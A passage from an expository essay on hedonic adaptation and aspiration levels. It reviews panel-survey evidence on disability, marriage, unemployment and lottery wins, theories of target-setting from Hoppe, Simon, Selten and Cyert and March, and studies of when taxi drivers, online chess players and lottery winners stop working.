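So the answer depends on the statistical method. A fixed-effects analysis compares each person only with herself in other years, while a random-effects analysis also uses differences between people. For example, a man might rate his life at 4 for years, drop to 3 after a disabling illness and then climb to 3.5. Compared with his own past, he has regained half of what he lost. He is still 1.8 points below the average Briton without a disability, who answers about 5.3, but 1.3 points of that gap existed before his illness. People who become disabled do tend to be less satisfied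 beforehand, as the starting point of 4.8 shows.

Oswald and Powdthavee think this is why they disagree with Lucas, whose method was closer to random effects, but they say they could not resolve all the differences. Comparing a person with herself over time seems the better way to study how her feelings change. Their percentages are still rough. When they kept only people who had answered in every wave, their estimate of adaptation to severe disability rose from about 30% to more than 60%, and they could no longer rule out complete adaptation to moderate disability.

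Some people's health improves after they become disabled, which looks like adaptation in the data, while other people's health gets worse, which hides adaptation. Schimmack argues that many of Lucas's participants were older people whose disability was one stage of a general decline, so their lack of adaptation is weak evidence about a young person who loses a leg. Oswald and Powdthavee checked the small number of people disabled by accidents. These people's satisfaction fell by almost two points and regained slightly more than half of that within two years.

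A 2014 study by Bogart, described in the Replication Index chapter, suggests why recovery may stall. Bogart found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with life than people who acquired one later. The number of years someone had lived with the disability mattered less than whether she had ever lived without it. Schimmack attributes this to people's ideals, which those born disabled form around the disability and others have to revise. The patients in the 1978 study, who idealized their past, may also have had difficulty revising their ideals, and so may the Russian exiles whose memoirs Parducci read. An adaptation level that simply tracks recent experience would not produce the pattern Bogart found. But Bogart compared different people, and those born with a disability may differ from the others in other ways.

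### Feeling better or answering differently

All these results depend on what people mean by the numbers they choose. In Oswald and Powdthavee's example, someone who uses a wheelchair might answer that she is "a happy 7, bearing in mind that I am disabled". She would then feel no better than before, and only her use of the scale would have changed. Stevens raised the same doubt about Helson's weights.

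Oswald and Powdthavee reply that long-term disability still lowers people's answers, which it shouldn't do if people had reset the scale to their new situation. That rules out a complete reset, but a partial one could still produce an apparent recovery of 30% or 50%. Oswald and Powdthavee also found a recovery on a questionnaire about psychological distress, which asks about particular symptoms instead of life in general. This is some evidence that the recovery is real, but the questionnaire's standard answers include "no more than usual", and a person's idea of what is usual may have changed after three years of disability.

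The objection weakens some findings more than others. If people raise their standards for a "10" after good fortune and lower them after bad, surveys will overstate how far they adapt. Disabled people may therefore have recovered less than their answers suggest, and the families in the housing experiment may not have lost all of their gain when they went back to their old quality-of-life ratings. For the objection to explain the housing result, though, the families would also have had to rescale their answers about life in general but not their answers about housing. The Swedish winners' lasting satisfaction is fairly safe, since a change in how they used the scale would have hidden part of their gain.

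There is also a little evidence that doesn't rely on ratings, which is better still. In an earlier study of Swedish lottery players by the same team as the lottery survey, winners used fewer prescribed mental health drugs. The reduction was 0.023 standard deviations per $100,000, close to the 0.013 the team later estimated from the questionnaire. This suggests that the small survey effect on mental health is about right, though it doesn't show how disabled people use a satisfaction scale.

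The steps on a scale may also be unequal. Going from 2 to 3 could be a much bigger improvement than going from 8 to 9, and some economists have shown that results can reverse if one stretches the scale enough. Lindqvist and colleagues calculated how much stretching would eliminate the effect they found on life satisfaction. The difference in satisfaction between people at the 0.1th and 1st percentiles, who are all very dissatisfied, would have to be more than 100 times the difference between people at the 10th and 99.9th, which hardly anyone would believe.

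### Marriage, divorce and losing a job

Diener and colleagues used this kind of evidence to revise the treadmill theory in 2006. They had already rejected the idea that everyone has the same neutral set point, and they added that set points can change and that people differ in how far they adapt. In a 17-year German panel, 24% of people's satisfaction changed significantly between the first five years and the last five. For 9%, the change was about two standard deviations or more, enough to move an average person close to the top or bottom of the population.

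The table gives typical results for several events. They are averages, and the last column gives the main reason for caution.

| Event | Life satisfaction afterwards | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Returns to its earlier level in about two years | Many couples already lived together |
| Death of a spouse | Nearly recovers in seven or eight years | Recovery varies widely |
| Divorce | Disputed | A new partner may explain recovery |
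| Unemployment | Stays low | It recovers when people find work |
| Disability | Recovers partly or hardly at all | Health keeps changing |
| Lottery win | Stays higher for at least a decade | Nobody surveyed the first five years |

Marriage is the standard example of full adaptation. Lucas found that satisfaction peaks around the wedding and falls back within a couple of years, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*. But the wedding is a poor marker of when someone's life changes, because many German couples live together for years beforehand. Zimmermann and Easterlin took this into account in 2006 and found that single people became happier when they moved in with a partner and happier again around the wedding, according to the Replication Index chapter. Their satisfaction then fell back to what it had been when they were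 living together before the wedding. That was still higher than when they were single, so the gain from living with a partner apparently lasted.

Schimmack's own analysis of the German survey supports the same conclusion. People with a partner throughout an eight-year period rated their lives at 7.27 out of 10, and people without one at 6.70. Happier people may find partners more easily, so this comparison is weaker evidence than following the same people as they gain or lose a partner.

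The evidence on divorce seems contradictory. Diener and colleagues list it among the events with lasting effects. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, also used German data and could not rule out complete adaptation to divorce, marriage, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off. Diener and Lucas worked on both papers. Failing to rule out complete adaptation is weaker than showing it, so the papers conflict less than they seem to. The remaining difference may depend on whether people find a new partner. In Schimmack's figures, people who had lost a partner some years earlier and not found another were about as satisfied as those who had been alone all along.

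A similar distinction applies to work, between a layoff, which is an event, and unemployment, which is a continuing condition. Clark and colleagues found little sign that men adapt to unemployment, even though people may adapt completely to a layoff, after which many soon have another job. The Replication Index chapter reports that satisfaction stays low while people are unemployed and rises when they find work. If the treadmill theory were right, people who had got used to unemployment would be unusually happy when hired, but the chapter reports no such effect. In German data, much of the loss of satisfaction comes through lower satisfaction with household income.

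The term "hedonic adaptation" applies only while the circumstance stays the same. A mother who is distressed by her baby's cleft lip and recovers once surgeons repair it hasn't adapted, because the problem is gone. Mothers of children with Down syndrome, whose situation continues, showed a lasting drop in life satisfaction of 0.66 standard deviations in the same comparison.

Averages can also hide what happens to individuals. In the marriage data, many people had not returned to their earlier level of satisfaction years after the wedding. Some were still well above it and others had fallen below it, but these changes roughly canceled out, so the average returned to its starting point. People who had been less satisfied when single tended to gain the most, perhaps because they had had less company.

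Diener and colleagues conclude that an automatic process, like eyes adjusting to the dark, can't explain such differences. They mention Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler's theory that people adapt to whatever stops attracting their attention. This would fit both the new houses, which people stop noticing, and unemployment, which someone short of money is reminded of every day. No one had rigorously tested the theory when Diener and colleagues wrote, and it risks being circular unless researchers measure attention separately from happiness.

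### Satisfaction and daily feelings

Most panel surveys ask about life satisfaction, so there is much less evidence on how affect (how good or bad people feel from day to day) changes over the years. The best summary is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) pooled 313 samples, with 65,911 people in total, to study marriage, divorce, bereavement, childbirth, unemployment, reemployment, retirement and moving. Most of these events had stronger and more consistent effects on satisfaction than on affect. Whether an event is supposed to be desirable did not determine its effect. Buecker et al. (2023) cite the same work for the conclusion that major events tend to influence satisfaction for longer than affect.

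The Swedish lottery fits this pattern, since the effect on happiness was less than half the effect on life satisfaction. The gap is surprising, because answers to the two questions correlated at 0.86 and the happiness question, which began with "All things considered", also invited people to evaluate their lives. The gap narrowed when the researchers left out the largest prizes. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, the effect on happiness was 0.038, just short of statistical significance, so a lasting gain in happiness is also possible. If winners' daily feelings improved little, the survey can't show whether they rose and then faded or never rose much.

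This is the opposite of what Kahneman's aspiration treadmill predicts, as were the results of his team's Texas study.

Some studies of affect found rapid recovery after severe illness or injury. In a 1982 study by Silver, people with spinal cord injuries reported strong negative feelings one week after the accident, but two months after it happiness was their strongest emotion. In 2005 Riis and colleagues asked people on kidney dialysis about their mood repeatedly during the day and found little evidence that they were less happy than healthy people. The dialysis study compared patients with other people and had no measurements from before the illness, so it is weaker evidence of adaptation than a panel survey.

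These findings are compatible with the lasting drop in satisfaction that Lucas found among disabled people. A man may enjoy his lunch and his friends as much as he did before his accident, and still think his life is worse and badly want to walk again.

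## How people reset their targets after success and failure

The injured man who still wants to walk has kept his old aspiration level, even though his daily feelings have recovered. Someone else with the same injury might settle for getting around well in a wheelchair. Psychologists have studied how people adjust such targets since about 1930, when Kurt Lewin's research group in Berlin gave people small tasks and watched what they aimed for next.

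### Aiming at a dartboard

Tamara Dembo, a member of the group, coined the term "level of aspiration", and her colleague Ferdinand Hoppe published an influential study of it in 1930. According to Sternek's *Erfolg und Misserfolg* ("Success and Failure"), Hoppe found that no particular score makes people feel successful, because the same result is a success for someone who aimed at it and a failure for someone who aimed higher. People usually raised their level after a success and lowered it after a failure, but only if the result occurred more than once and they credited or blamed themselves for it. A beginner who hits the bull's-eye by luck, for example, doesn't start aiming to hit it every time.

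Lewin, Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears summed up the research in 1944 and divided a trial into four steps. A player gets a score, sets a target for the next attempt, makes the attempt, and reacts to the result. Suppose she scores 10 at darts, aims for 14 and gets 8. Her target was 4 points above her last score (the goal discrepancy), and her result was 6 points below her target (the attainment discrepancy). Typically, she is disappointed and aims lower on the next throw.

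Theobald et al. (2025) combined 28 studies of how people revise their goals and found a clear pattern of raising them after success, which supports that half of Hoppe's rule. They also note that psychologists still lack a model of how, and how much, people revise their goals.

These experiments may not all have measured what people wanted. In *Level of aspiration as a case of judgmental activity*, Harvey and Sherif (1951) had 140 high school and college students throw darts from 15 feet. Each student took ten practice throws and then 50 more, and before each throw announced the score she actually expected to make. This is a prediction, and a student who finds that she throws better than she thought will predict higher scores even if she doesn't care about darts. According to *A Review of Procedural Variations in Level of Aspiration Studies*, other experimenters let people choose how difficult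 the next task should be, and a person who chooses a harder task has at least acted on her target. Some also gave people made-up scores, so the experimenter decided who succeeded. This makes it easier to tell whether success itself raises the target, because with real scores, skilled people might both succeed more and aim higher.

People also adjust their targets when they learn how others did. Harvey and Sherif describe an experiment by Chapman and Volkmann, who told people what literary critics or workers on a government relief program had supposedly scored on the same task. People lowered their aspirations after hearing the critics' score and raised them after hearing the relief workers' score. They evidently considered whose score it was and whether they could expect to beat it.

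Some of Hoppe's participants broke the rule by continuing after repeated failures without aiming lower, or by quitting abruptly after a single success. He explained both by people's wish to think well of themselves, which makes them seek success and avoid failure at the same time. Quitting after a success removes the risk of failing on the next attempt.

He also distinguished the momentary goal, which moves after each success or failure, from an underlying ideal goal, which stays fairly constant. A rising target may therefore stop at the ideal goal. A pianist who plays a piece a little faster every week has a rising target, but she will stop raising it when she reaches the tempo on the page. Someone who watched her for only a month might conclude that she would never be satisfied. Similarly, an experiment with 50 throws can show that targets rise after success, but not whether they would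 ever stop rising.

### Simon's house seller

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon borrowed the aspiration level from psychology to explain how people make decisions. He argued that people can't do the calculations economists attributed to them, such as listing every option and working out the value of every consequence, but that looking for a good-enough option is much easier. Simon tried this on two chess positions. He estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves allowed about 10^24 variations, but that a player who searched only for clearly winning positions could examine fewer than 100.

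A fixed standard can be too high for any option to meet, or so low that many options meet it and it hardly helps anyone choose. Simon therefore suggested, as a principle he called vague, that a person's aspiration level rises when she finds satisfactory options easily and falls when she has trouble finding them. Lowering the level ensures that she eventually finds something acceptable, and raising it narrows the acceptable options to a few.

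Simon's main example is a man selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price and must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows how likely each offer is. On any day, this price equals the average price the seller can expect if he refuses that day's offers and acts sensibly from then on.

Suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to be any amount between $10,000 and $20,000, and the man must sell within three days. On the third day he has to take whatever comes, which will average $15,000, so on the second day he should refuse anything below $15,000. There is a 50% chance that the second day's offer will be higher than that, in which case it will average $17,500. With two days left, he can therefore expect (17,500 + 15,000)/2, or $16,250, which is the lowest offer he should accept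 on the first day. His minimum falls from $16,250 to $15,000 to nothing, even though he wants the money as much as ever.

Few sellers know the odds of getting a given offer. Simon thought that an ordinary seller starts with a high price, watches the offers, and moves the price down or up until he accepts one. He behaves similarly to a seller who knows the odds and calculates the best price to accept. So a moving aspiration level can be a simple way to approximate maximization rather than an alternative to it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) proved that, under certain conditions, a decision maker with sufficiently ambitious targets ends up choosing optimally.

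According to Simon's principle, a person's standards stay modest when good options are scarce and rise when they are easy to find. Similarly, in Ana's case, the burden of effort limited her less as work became easier. The principle gives no point at which she would stop raising her standards in a world full of better options.

Failure doesn't have to lower the target. Simon pointed out that a person who finds nothing satisfactory can also look at options she had ignored before. The more persistent she is, the more she widens the search and the less she lowers her standard. In an experiment described in *Satisficing search versus aspiration adaptation in sales competition* (2011), participants acted as competing sellers and stated the profit they aspired to. When their plans could not deliver it, they had to change how much they sold, what they believed about their competitor, or the profit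 they aspired to.

### Several goals at once

Simon's seller cares only about price. The economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory for people who have several goals and no way to combine them into a single measure. He published it in German with Heinz Sauermann in 1962. *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Selten, 1996) presented it in English as a general model of behavior that does not optimize.

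In this theory, an aspiration level is a list of targets, one for each goal. Say Ana is looking for a new job and wants at least $100,000 a year, a commute of at most 40 minutes, and three free evenings a week. If no job meets the whole list, she gives up one step on the goal she is most willing to compromise on, perhaps by accepting a 50-minute commute. If a job does meet the list, she tries to improve the most urgent goal by one step, say to $105,000. If no job pays that much and also meets her other two targets, she tries the next most urgent goal. She stops when she can't improve any target by a step without relaxing another.

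She never has to decide how many dollars a free evening is worth. Her choice depends on which goal she treats as most urgent and on the size of her steps, so two people with the same job offers and the same starting list can choose different jobs.

The list does restrain Ana. A job that pays $300,000 but leaves her no free evenings fails to meet her targets, however high the salary, whereas someone who maximized a single weighted total might take it. But the list covers only what she included, and she might have forgotten office noise. She also stops raising her targets only because no available job meets higher ones, so she can start again if a better employer moves to town. Selten's process therefore limits how lopsided her choice becomes, but not how much she wants overall.

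People seem to reason somewhat as aspiration adaptation theory describes. In *Modeling agents based on aspiration adaptation theory*, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2012) asked people how they would solve two simple optimization problems, and studied computer agents that another group wrote for the same problems, as well as negotiations over five or six issues. The overwhelming majority of both people and automated agents used key elements of the theory, even where they could have used an optimal solution. This is good evidence for the general approach, but checking whether people use elements of a theory is a looser test than checking whether they follow its rules step by step. The method a programmer chooses for a small problem is also weak evidence of what she wants from her own life.

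### A rule with numbers

Richard Cyert and James March (1963) proposed a rule for companies that is easier to calculate with. Luo and Shinkle (2024) summarize it as a learning process in which an organization sets its aspiration level from its past aspiration, its past performance, and the past performance of comparable organizations. In its simplest form, the next target is a weighted average of the three:

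T(t+1) = aT(t) + bP(t) + cS(t), where a + b + c = 1.

T is the target, P is the company's own performance, and S is the performance of the others. If the company ignores the others, c is zero and the rule becomes T(t+1) = T(t) + b[P(t) − T(t)]. This has the same form as the updating rule for the adaptation level, with the target in place of what a person is used to. But the meaning differs, because a company that has raised its sales target will try to sell more, while a person who has become used to her salary may do nothing about it.

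*Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, a 2002 field study, tested the rule outside the laboratory. It replicated the finding of earlier controlled studies by Glynn and colleagues and by Lant that the previous target and the attainment discrepancy both help predict the next target. Laboratory participants also tend to set their targets somewhat optimistically and don't always adjust them in small steps, and a weighted average leaves out both tendencies.

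The optimism may look like a detail, but it can change the long-run result completely. Suppose the company gives equal weight to its last target and its own performance, and then adds a margin m:

T(t+1) = 0.5T(t) + 0.5P(t) + m

The table starts with a target of 10. In the first three columns of targets, performance stays at 14. In the last column, the company improves just enough to meet each new target.

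| Period | No margin | Margin of +1 | Margin of −1 | Margin of +1, every target just met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 13 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 15.25 | 11.75 | 13 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 20 |

Without a margin, the target approaches 14 but never passes what the company has already achieved. Success raises the target every period, but this is harmless because it only brings the target into line with performance. With a margin of +1, the target settles at 16, which is 2 above performance. In general, it settles at P + m/b, where P is performance, m is the margin and b is the weight the company gives to its recent performance, so a smaller weight leads to a larger gap.

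If the company then finds a way to reach 16, the next target is 17. The target keeps rising by 1 per period as long as the company meets it each time. If the margin were 5% instead of a fixed amount, the target would double about every 14 periods.

With a negative margin, the target settles below performance, at 12 in the table, and the company can relax. If it only just meets each target, the target falls by 1 every period. Something similar may happen to people who are poor or discouraged. In what economists call an "aspiration trap", low hopes lead to little effort, and the poor results then seem to confirm the low hopes. Flechtner (2016) discusses the evidence for such traps and how role models and peers influence what people aspire to.

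The sign of the margin therefore determines whether adjustment restrains pursuit or escalates it. For people who are doing well, the margin is probably positive. Lewin thought that a successful person typically sets the next goal a little above the last achievement, and so keeps raising it. But targets can keep rising only if performance does too. If the company can never do better than 20, its target stops at 22 and its results are always disappointing. And if Hoppe was right about ideal goals, the margin may shrink to nothing as a person gets close to what she wanted all along.

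Simon suspected that people adjust their targets upward and downward at different speeds. This difference can act like a margin when results fluctuate. Suppose performance alternates between 14 and 10, and the target moves half of the way toward a good result but only a quarter of the way toward a bad one. The target eventually alternates between 13.2 and 12.4, averaging 12.8, while performance averages 12. But the target never passes 14. Even a person who never lowered her target would only come to expect her best result every time. So the asymmetry can make people chronically dissatisfied, but it can't by itself make their targets grow forever.

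Comparison with others has a similar effect. If the company gives equal weight to its own performance of 14 and a competitor's 20, its target settles at 17 if it adds no margin. When two companies watch each other and each only just meets its own target, their targets move towards a common level and stay there. The targets escalate only if at least one company aims above the average of what both have achieved.

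### Income and the Easterlin paradox

In income surveys, Stutzer found that the income people consider "sufficient" is linked to their own income and to local incomes. This is what one would expect if people set their targets partly by what they earn and partly by what their neighbors earn, similar to Cyert and March's rule.

But the correlation has other possible explanations. People who want more money may work longer hours and choose better-paid professions, in which case high aspirations cause high incomes. People in expensive towns may also need more money to live the same way. And since Stutzer's average respondent already earned more than the "sufficient" amount, these answers look more like targets set below people's current income than targets slightly above it. Asking what income people hope to have in five years could easily give the opposite impression.

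Easterlin's 2001 theory of income and happiness centers on rising aspirations. He assumed that young adults start with fairly similar material aspirations, so those who earn more are closer to what they want and are happier. As their incomes grow, their aspirations grow too, and they end up about as happy as they started. People don't foresee this. They judge a future income by their present aspirations, so they expect to be happier than they turn out to be, much like people on Brickman and Campbell's treadmill.

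Easterlin meant the theory to explain a puzzle he pointed out in 1974, which economists now call the Easterlin paradox. At any one time, richer people are happier on average than poorer people in the same country. But he found that when a whole country gets richer over several decades, its people do not become happier. His main example is the United States, where real income per person has risen greatly since the Second World War without a matching rise in reported happiness.

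The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008 with data from many more countries. They concluded that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income at similar rates within countries, between countries and over time. They argued that changes in survey questions had hidden an increase in Japan, long cited as an example of economic growth without rising happiness. They accepted that Americans had not become happier.

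Easterlin and his coauthors replied that their critics had confused short-run and long-run changes. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so surveys over a short period will show income and happiness moving together. The data for several formerly communist countries also begin during a collapse and continue through the recovery. When Easterlin's group compared trends over ten years or more, they found no significant relationship between economic growth and happiness. Hardly anyone disputes that richer people are more satisfied than poorer people at a given time. The dispute over long-run trends continues, partly because few countries have long enough records of answers to the same question. The results also depend on which countries and years an analysis includes.

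Happiness might stay flat for several reasons, and only one of them, rising aspirations, implies that people now want more than their parents did. People may also stop noticing what they have, economic growth may bring longer commutes and more pollution, or respondents may change how they use the scale. If most of the extra income goes to the rich, average income can also rise without most people having much more to spend. Kahneman's tests of the aspiration treadmill are a reason not to assume that rising aspirations must be the explanation.

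The paradox would also be compatible with the lasting gains of the Swedish lottery winners. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that people set their income targets by Cyert and March's rule without a margin, and give equal weight to their own income and everyone else's. If only Ana gets a $50,000 raise, her target eventually rises by $25,000, and she stays $25,000 better off relative to it. If everybody gets the same raise, her target rises by the full $50,000 and the benefit disappears. A lottery winner's neighbors don't win with her, so her standards need not catch up with her wealth.

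The same arithmetic suggests that Ana's wants would stop growing once both her own income and other people's stopped rising. Her target would move by $50,000 and then stop changing. To keep wanting more in an economy without growth, she would need a positive margin or a habit of comparing herself only with people who have more than she does. Even then, a target above her income doesn't mean she will take the evening job.

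## Whether people stop when they reach a target

Surveys about "sufficient" incomes can't show whether Ana takes the evening job, because that is a matter of behavior. Economists have instead studied people whose decisions to stop are recorded, such as taxi drivers going home for the day, chess players logging off and lottery winners cutting back on work.

A target could act as a brake on those decisions, if people ease off once they reach it, or as a ratchet, if they pause briefly at most and then aim higher. People may also want only so much of something for reasons that have little to do with what they are used to. That limit should stay the same when their circumstances improve.

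### Taxi drivers on good days and bad days

A New York taxi driver decides after every fare whether to look for another. Hourly earnings vary from day to day, and one day's earnings are a poor predictor of the next day's. Standard economic theory therefore predicts that drivers work longer on days when hourly earnings are high and go home early when they are low.

In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) found that drivers in two of their three samples worked fewer hours when hourly earnings were higher. Among inexperienced drivers, hours fell by roughly 1% for every 1% rise in hourly earnings, as they would if drivers went home after earning a fixed amount.

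Such a rule lowers a driver's earnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver always stops at $240 and makes $24 an hour on Monday and $40 on Tuesday. He works ten hours on Monday and six on Tuesday, and earns $480 in total. If he had worked eight hours each day, he would have earned $512 for the same 16 hours.

The 1997 team's explanation drew on loss aversion, the tendency to mind falling short of a reference point more than one enjoys exceeding it by the same amount. A driver who is $20 short of his usual earnings badly wants that $20, but the next $20 matters much less to him. Crawford and Meng, in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, trace the idea to Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky.

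The economist Henry Farber raised several objections. One concerns hourly earnings, which researchers calculate by dividing a day's income by the hours worked. If a driver's paper log shows ten hours when he really worked eight, the day looks longer and worse paid than it was, and enough such errors will make drivers seem to work more when pay is low. The 1997 team had tried to avoid this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day. Farber replied that on some days the same conditions affect all drivers' pay and hours. On a holiday, for instance, many drivers may want to get home early, and the shortage of cabs then raises the earnings of those who stay out.

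In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber tested more directly whether, among drivers who had worked the same number of hours, those who had earned more were more likely to stop. He found that 10% higher earnings went with a 1.2% higher chance of stopping, but his data were compatible with anything from a 2% decrease to a 4.4% increase. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), he estimated each driver's target and found that it varied a lot from day to day and that most shifts ended before the driver reached it. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015), he used five years of electronic trip records and found that drivers generally worked more when pay was better, whether or not they expected the increase, but about a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers worked less.

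### A target that catches up within hours

Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, suggest that these results conflict because drivers have a target that moves during the shift. Their data cover every fare in the city's licensed yellow cabs in 2013, about 173 million trips. A typical driver made 22 trips in a shift and took in about $270, or $31 an hour.

They compared trips that ended about 8.5 hours into a shift, when a driver has a 13.2% chance of stopping after any given trip. They allowed for differences between drivers, times of day, neighborhoods and weather. A driver who had earned 10% ($26) more than otherwise expected was 3% more likely to stop, which raised his chance from 13.2% to only about 13.6%. But the effect depended heavily on when he had earned the extra money.

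| Hour of the shift in which the extra $26 came in | Change in the chance of stopping at 8.5 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1% |
| 2 | +0.4% |
| 3 | −0.4% |
| 4 | +1.0% |
| 5 | +3.6% |
| 6 | +4.9% |
| 7 | +7.9% |
| 8 | +10.2% |

If the driver were comparing his total with a fixed sum, it wouldn't matter when the money arrived. Thakral and Tô's model has a reference point R that moves part of the way towards what the driver now expects to earn that day, E, after each trip:

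R(t) = θR(t−1) + (1 − θ)E(t)

This is the same updating rule as for the adaptation level, with 1 − θ in place of k. At the estimated θ of 0.84, the reference point absorbs about 40% of a surprise within an hour and about 90% within four. A dollar below the reference point matters about 2.6 times as much to the driver as a dollar above it.

Suppose a driver expects to make $270 and a lucky airport run brings him $50 more than usual. An hour later his reference point has risen to about $290, so he is still $30 closer to it than on an ordinary day and more inclined to quit. After four hours it has risen to about $315. He is then only $5 closer, and the airport run hardly affects when he goes home.

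The target restrains a driver only while it lags behind his earnings. A fixed target would stop him at the same sum every day, while one that adjusted instantly wouldn't restrain him at all, and he would just weigh his next fare against another half hour of driving. Adaptation therefore removes the restraint, but it does not seem to make him work longer than he would without a target. If a lucrative morning raised the target by more than the extra earnings, drivers would work longer than usual afterward, but the estimated effects of earnings in the first three hours are all close to zero. Earnings on the previous day made no significant difference either.

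Thakral and Tô argue that tiredness after a busy hour doesn't explain the effect of recent earnings on stopping, because the effect would then be much larger ten hours into a shift than at 8.5 hours, and it wasn't. They also looked at earnings that were high because traffic was moving quickly, which has little to do with a driver's effort. Recent earnings still mattered most, although these estimates were less precise. A coming drop in business doesn't explain the effect either, since a good hour tends to be followed by another.

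When drivers stop still depends far more on fatigue and fixed schedules than on money. Working ten more minutes raises the chance of stopping by over 7%, more than twice the effect of earning another $26. Two drivers usually share a cab and swap at five in the morning and five in the afternoon, so many drivers have to stop then regardless of what they've earned. Most drivers who go home after making about $270 are at the end of a long shift, so their stopping there isn't good evidence that $270 is enough for them.

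Studies of other workers give mixed results. Thakral and Tô list pear packers in California and swordfish crews in Hawaii who work less when pay is high, and Stockholm taxi drivers and Florida lobster fishermen who work more. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* supports income targeting. It studies what drivers in Singapore do after passengers book a cab and don't turn up, a kind of bad luck that is unusually easy to separate from other influences on how much drivers work.

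Some targets keep people working. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson studied 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya, many of whom aim to earn the cash they need that day. Pedaling passengers is exhausting, and Dupas and Robinson conjecture that the drivers set this target to keep themselves from quitting too early. If they are right, a driver without a target might earn less.

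### Chess players who quit while they are ahead

Players on the Free Internet Chess Server can look up their reference point, whereas researchers have to estimate a taxi driver's from his behavior. The server gives each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses, and it displays the player's best past rating on their profile. In *Personal bests as reference points*, Anderson and Green (2018) analyzed 133 million games by 70,000 players, who together set 284,000 personal bests.

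Among players who had just won a game, passing their previous best rating raised the chance of taking a break of at least an hour by 4.5 percentage points, from about 22% for those a point or so short of it to 26%. Players who quit one point above their old best typically stayed away for 816 minutes, and those who quit one point below it for 752. Both groups had just won and had nearly the same rating, so fatigue and habit are unlikely to explain the difference.

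Setting a personal best led some players to stop, but usually not for long. About three quarters played again within the hour, and those who did take a break typically stayed away only about an hour longer than they otherwise would have. When players came back, they had a higher best to beat. Anderson and Green estimate effort by comparing how often players win with how often their ratings predict they should. When players were just below a personal best, their win rates were about one percentage point above the trend, and the rates didn't drop after players passed it. Anderson and Green think players were probably already pursuing the next personal best.

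This looks like aspirations rising after each success, but a personal best rises by definition whenever a player beats it, whatever she wants. A better sign of changing motivation is that a new best took time to matter to players. Beating a record less than 20 games old raised the chance of quitting by 9%, compared with 20% for an older record.

Round numbers had the same proportional effect on quitting. Players whose ratings ended in 01 were 20% more likely to take a break than those whose ratings ended in 99. A rating of 1700 is not a level anyone is used to, so people can pause at a target that adaptation did not set.

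A player may also stop to protect her rating, since her next game could push it back below her best and everyone she plays can see it. Some of Hoppe's participants in Berlin similarly quit after a single success. A player who stops for this reason does so because she cares a lot about her rating, and partly about how it looks to other people, not because she has had enough. *Personal bests and gender* (2024), which covers 22 million official games, found that men and women behave very differently around their personal bests, both in how well they play and in whether they keep competing.

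### Working less after winning the lottery

Taking an hour off chess is a small decision, whereas a lottery win lets people change how they live for decades. As with the offer from Ana's aunt, the money comes without work. A prize makes a person richer without changing her hourly pay. A raise also makes her richer, which can lead her to work less, but it increases her pay for each hour, which can lead her to work more.

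*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) compares Swedish lottery players who won prizes of different sizes. Winners immediately cut their earnings modestly, and their earnings stayed lower. According to a model fitted to the data, a 20-year-old gives up about 17 cents of lifetime earnings for each dollar of unearned income, while a 60-year-old, with fewer working years left, gives up about 4 cents.

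Americans cut back considerably more. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) linked state lottery prizes to tax records from 1999 to 2016 and followed winners' earnings before and after the win. For every extra dollar of unearned income in a given year, a household earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on its earnings and spent 60 cents more. Yearly earnings fell by about $2.30 for each $100 won. At that rate, if Ana won $1 million after tax, she would earn $77,000 a year instead of $100,000. This is an average, and some winners quit their jobs right away while others change nothing.

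If Ana had a fixed income target and had already reached it, she would use the prize to replace her earnings, giving up at least a dollar of pay for each extra dollar a year. Winners in both countries give up much less. In a preliminary 2013 draft, Cesarini and colleagues also looked for signs that large prizes have disproportionate effects and found none. If many people stopped working once their wealth reached a certain sum, earnings would probably drop sharply around prizes of that size, though the drop could be harder to see if targets differed widely from person to person.

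The results fit a ratchet even less well. If winners' wants grew to match their new wealth, they would need money as much as before and go back to their old hours. In the 2013 draft, the effect on work stayed roughly constant for more than ten years, and Golosov and colleagues describe the American response as persistent. This persistence matches the lasting rise in Swedish winners' life satisfaction. One would expect both if becoming richer permanently made an extra dollar worth less to a person.

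But winners might keep working less for other reasons. Someone who leaves her job at 50 may be unable to get it back at 55, even if she now wants a second house. She may also have got used to free afternoons, so that adaptation makes her reluctant to give them up. And since a winner's neighbors don't get richer with her, these studies could miss increases in aspirations that come from social comparison.

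The size of the response also varies. Golosov and colleagues found that European estimates are smaller than their US estimates, even when they measure earnings and prizes in a comparable way. Within the United States, households in the top quarter of incomes cut their yearly earnings by $3.10 per $100 won, and those in the bottom quarter by $1.30. The richer households may not have cut their hours any more than the poorer ones, because a surgeon loses far more pay by taking a day off than a cashier does. The difference in earnings therefore doesn't show that people who earn more are closer to having enough.

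### Millionaires who want to be happier

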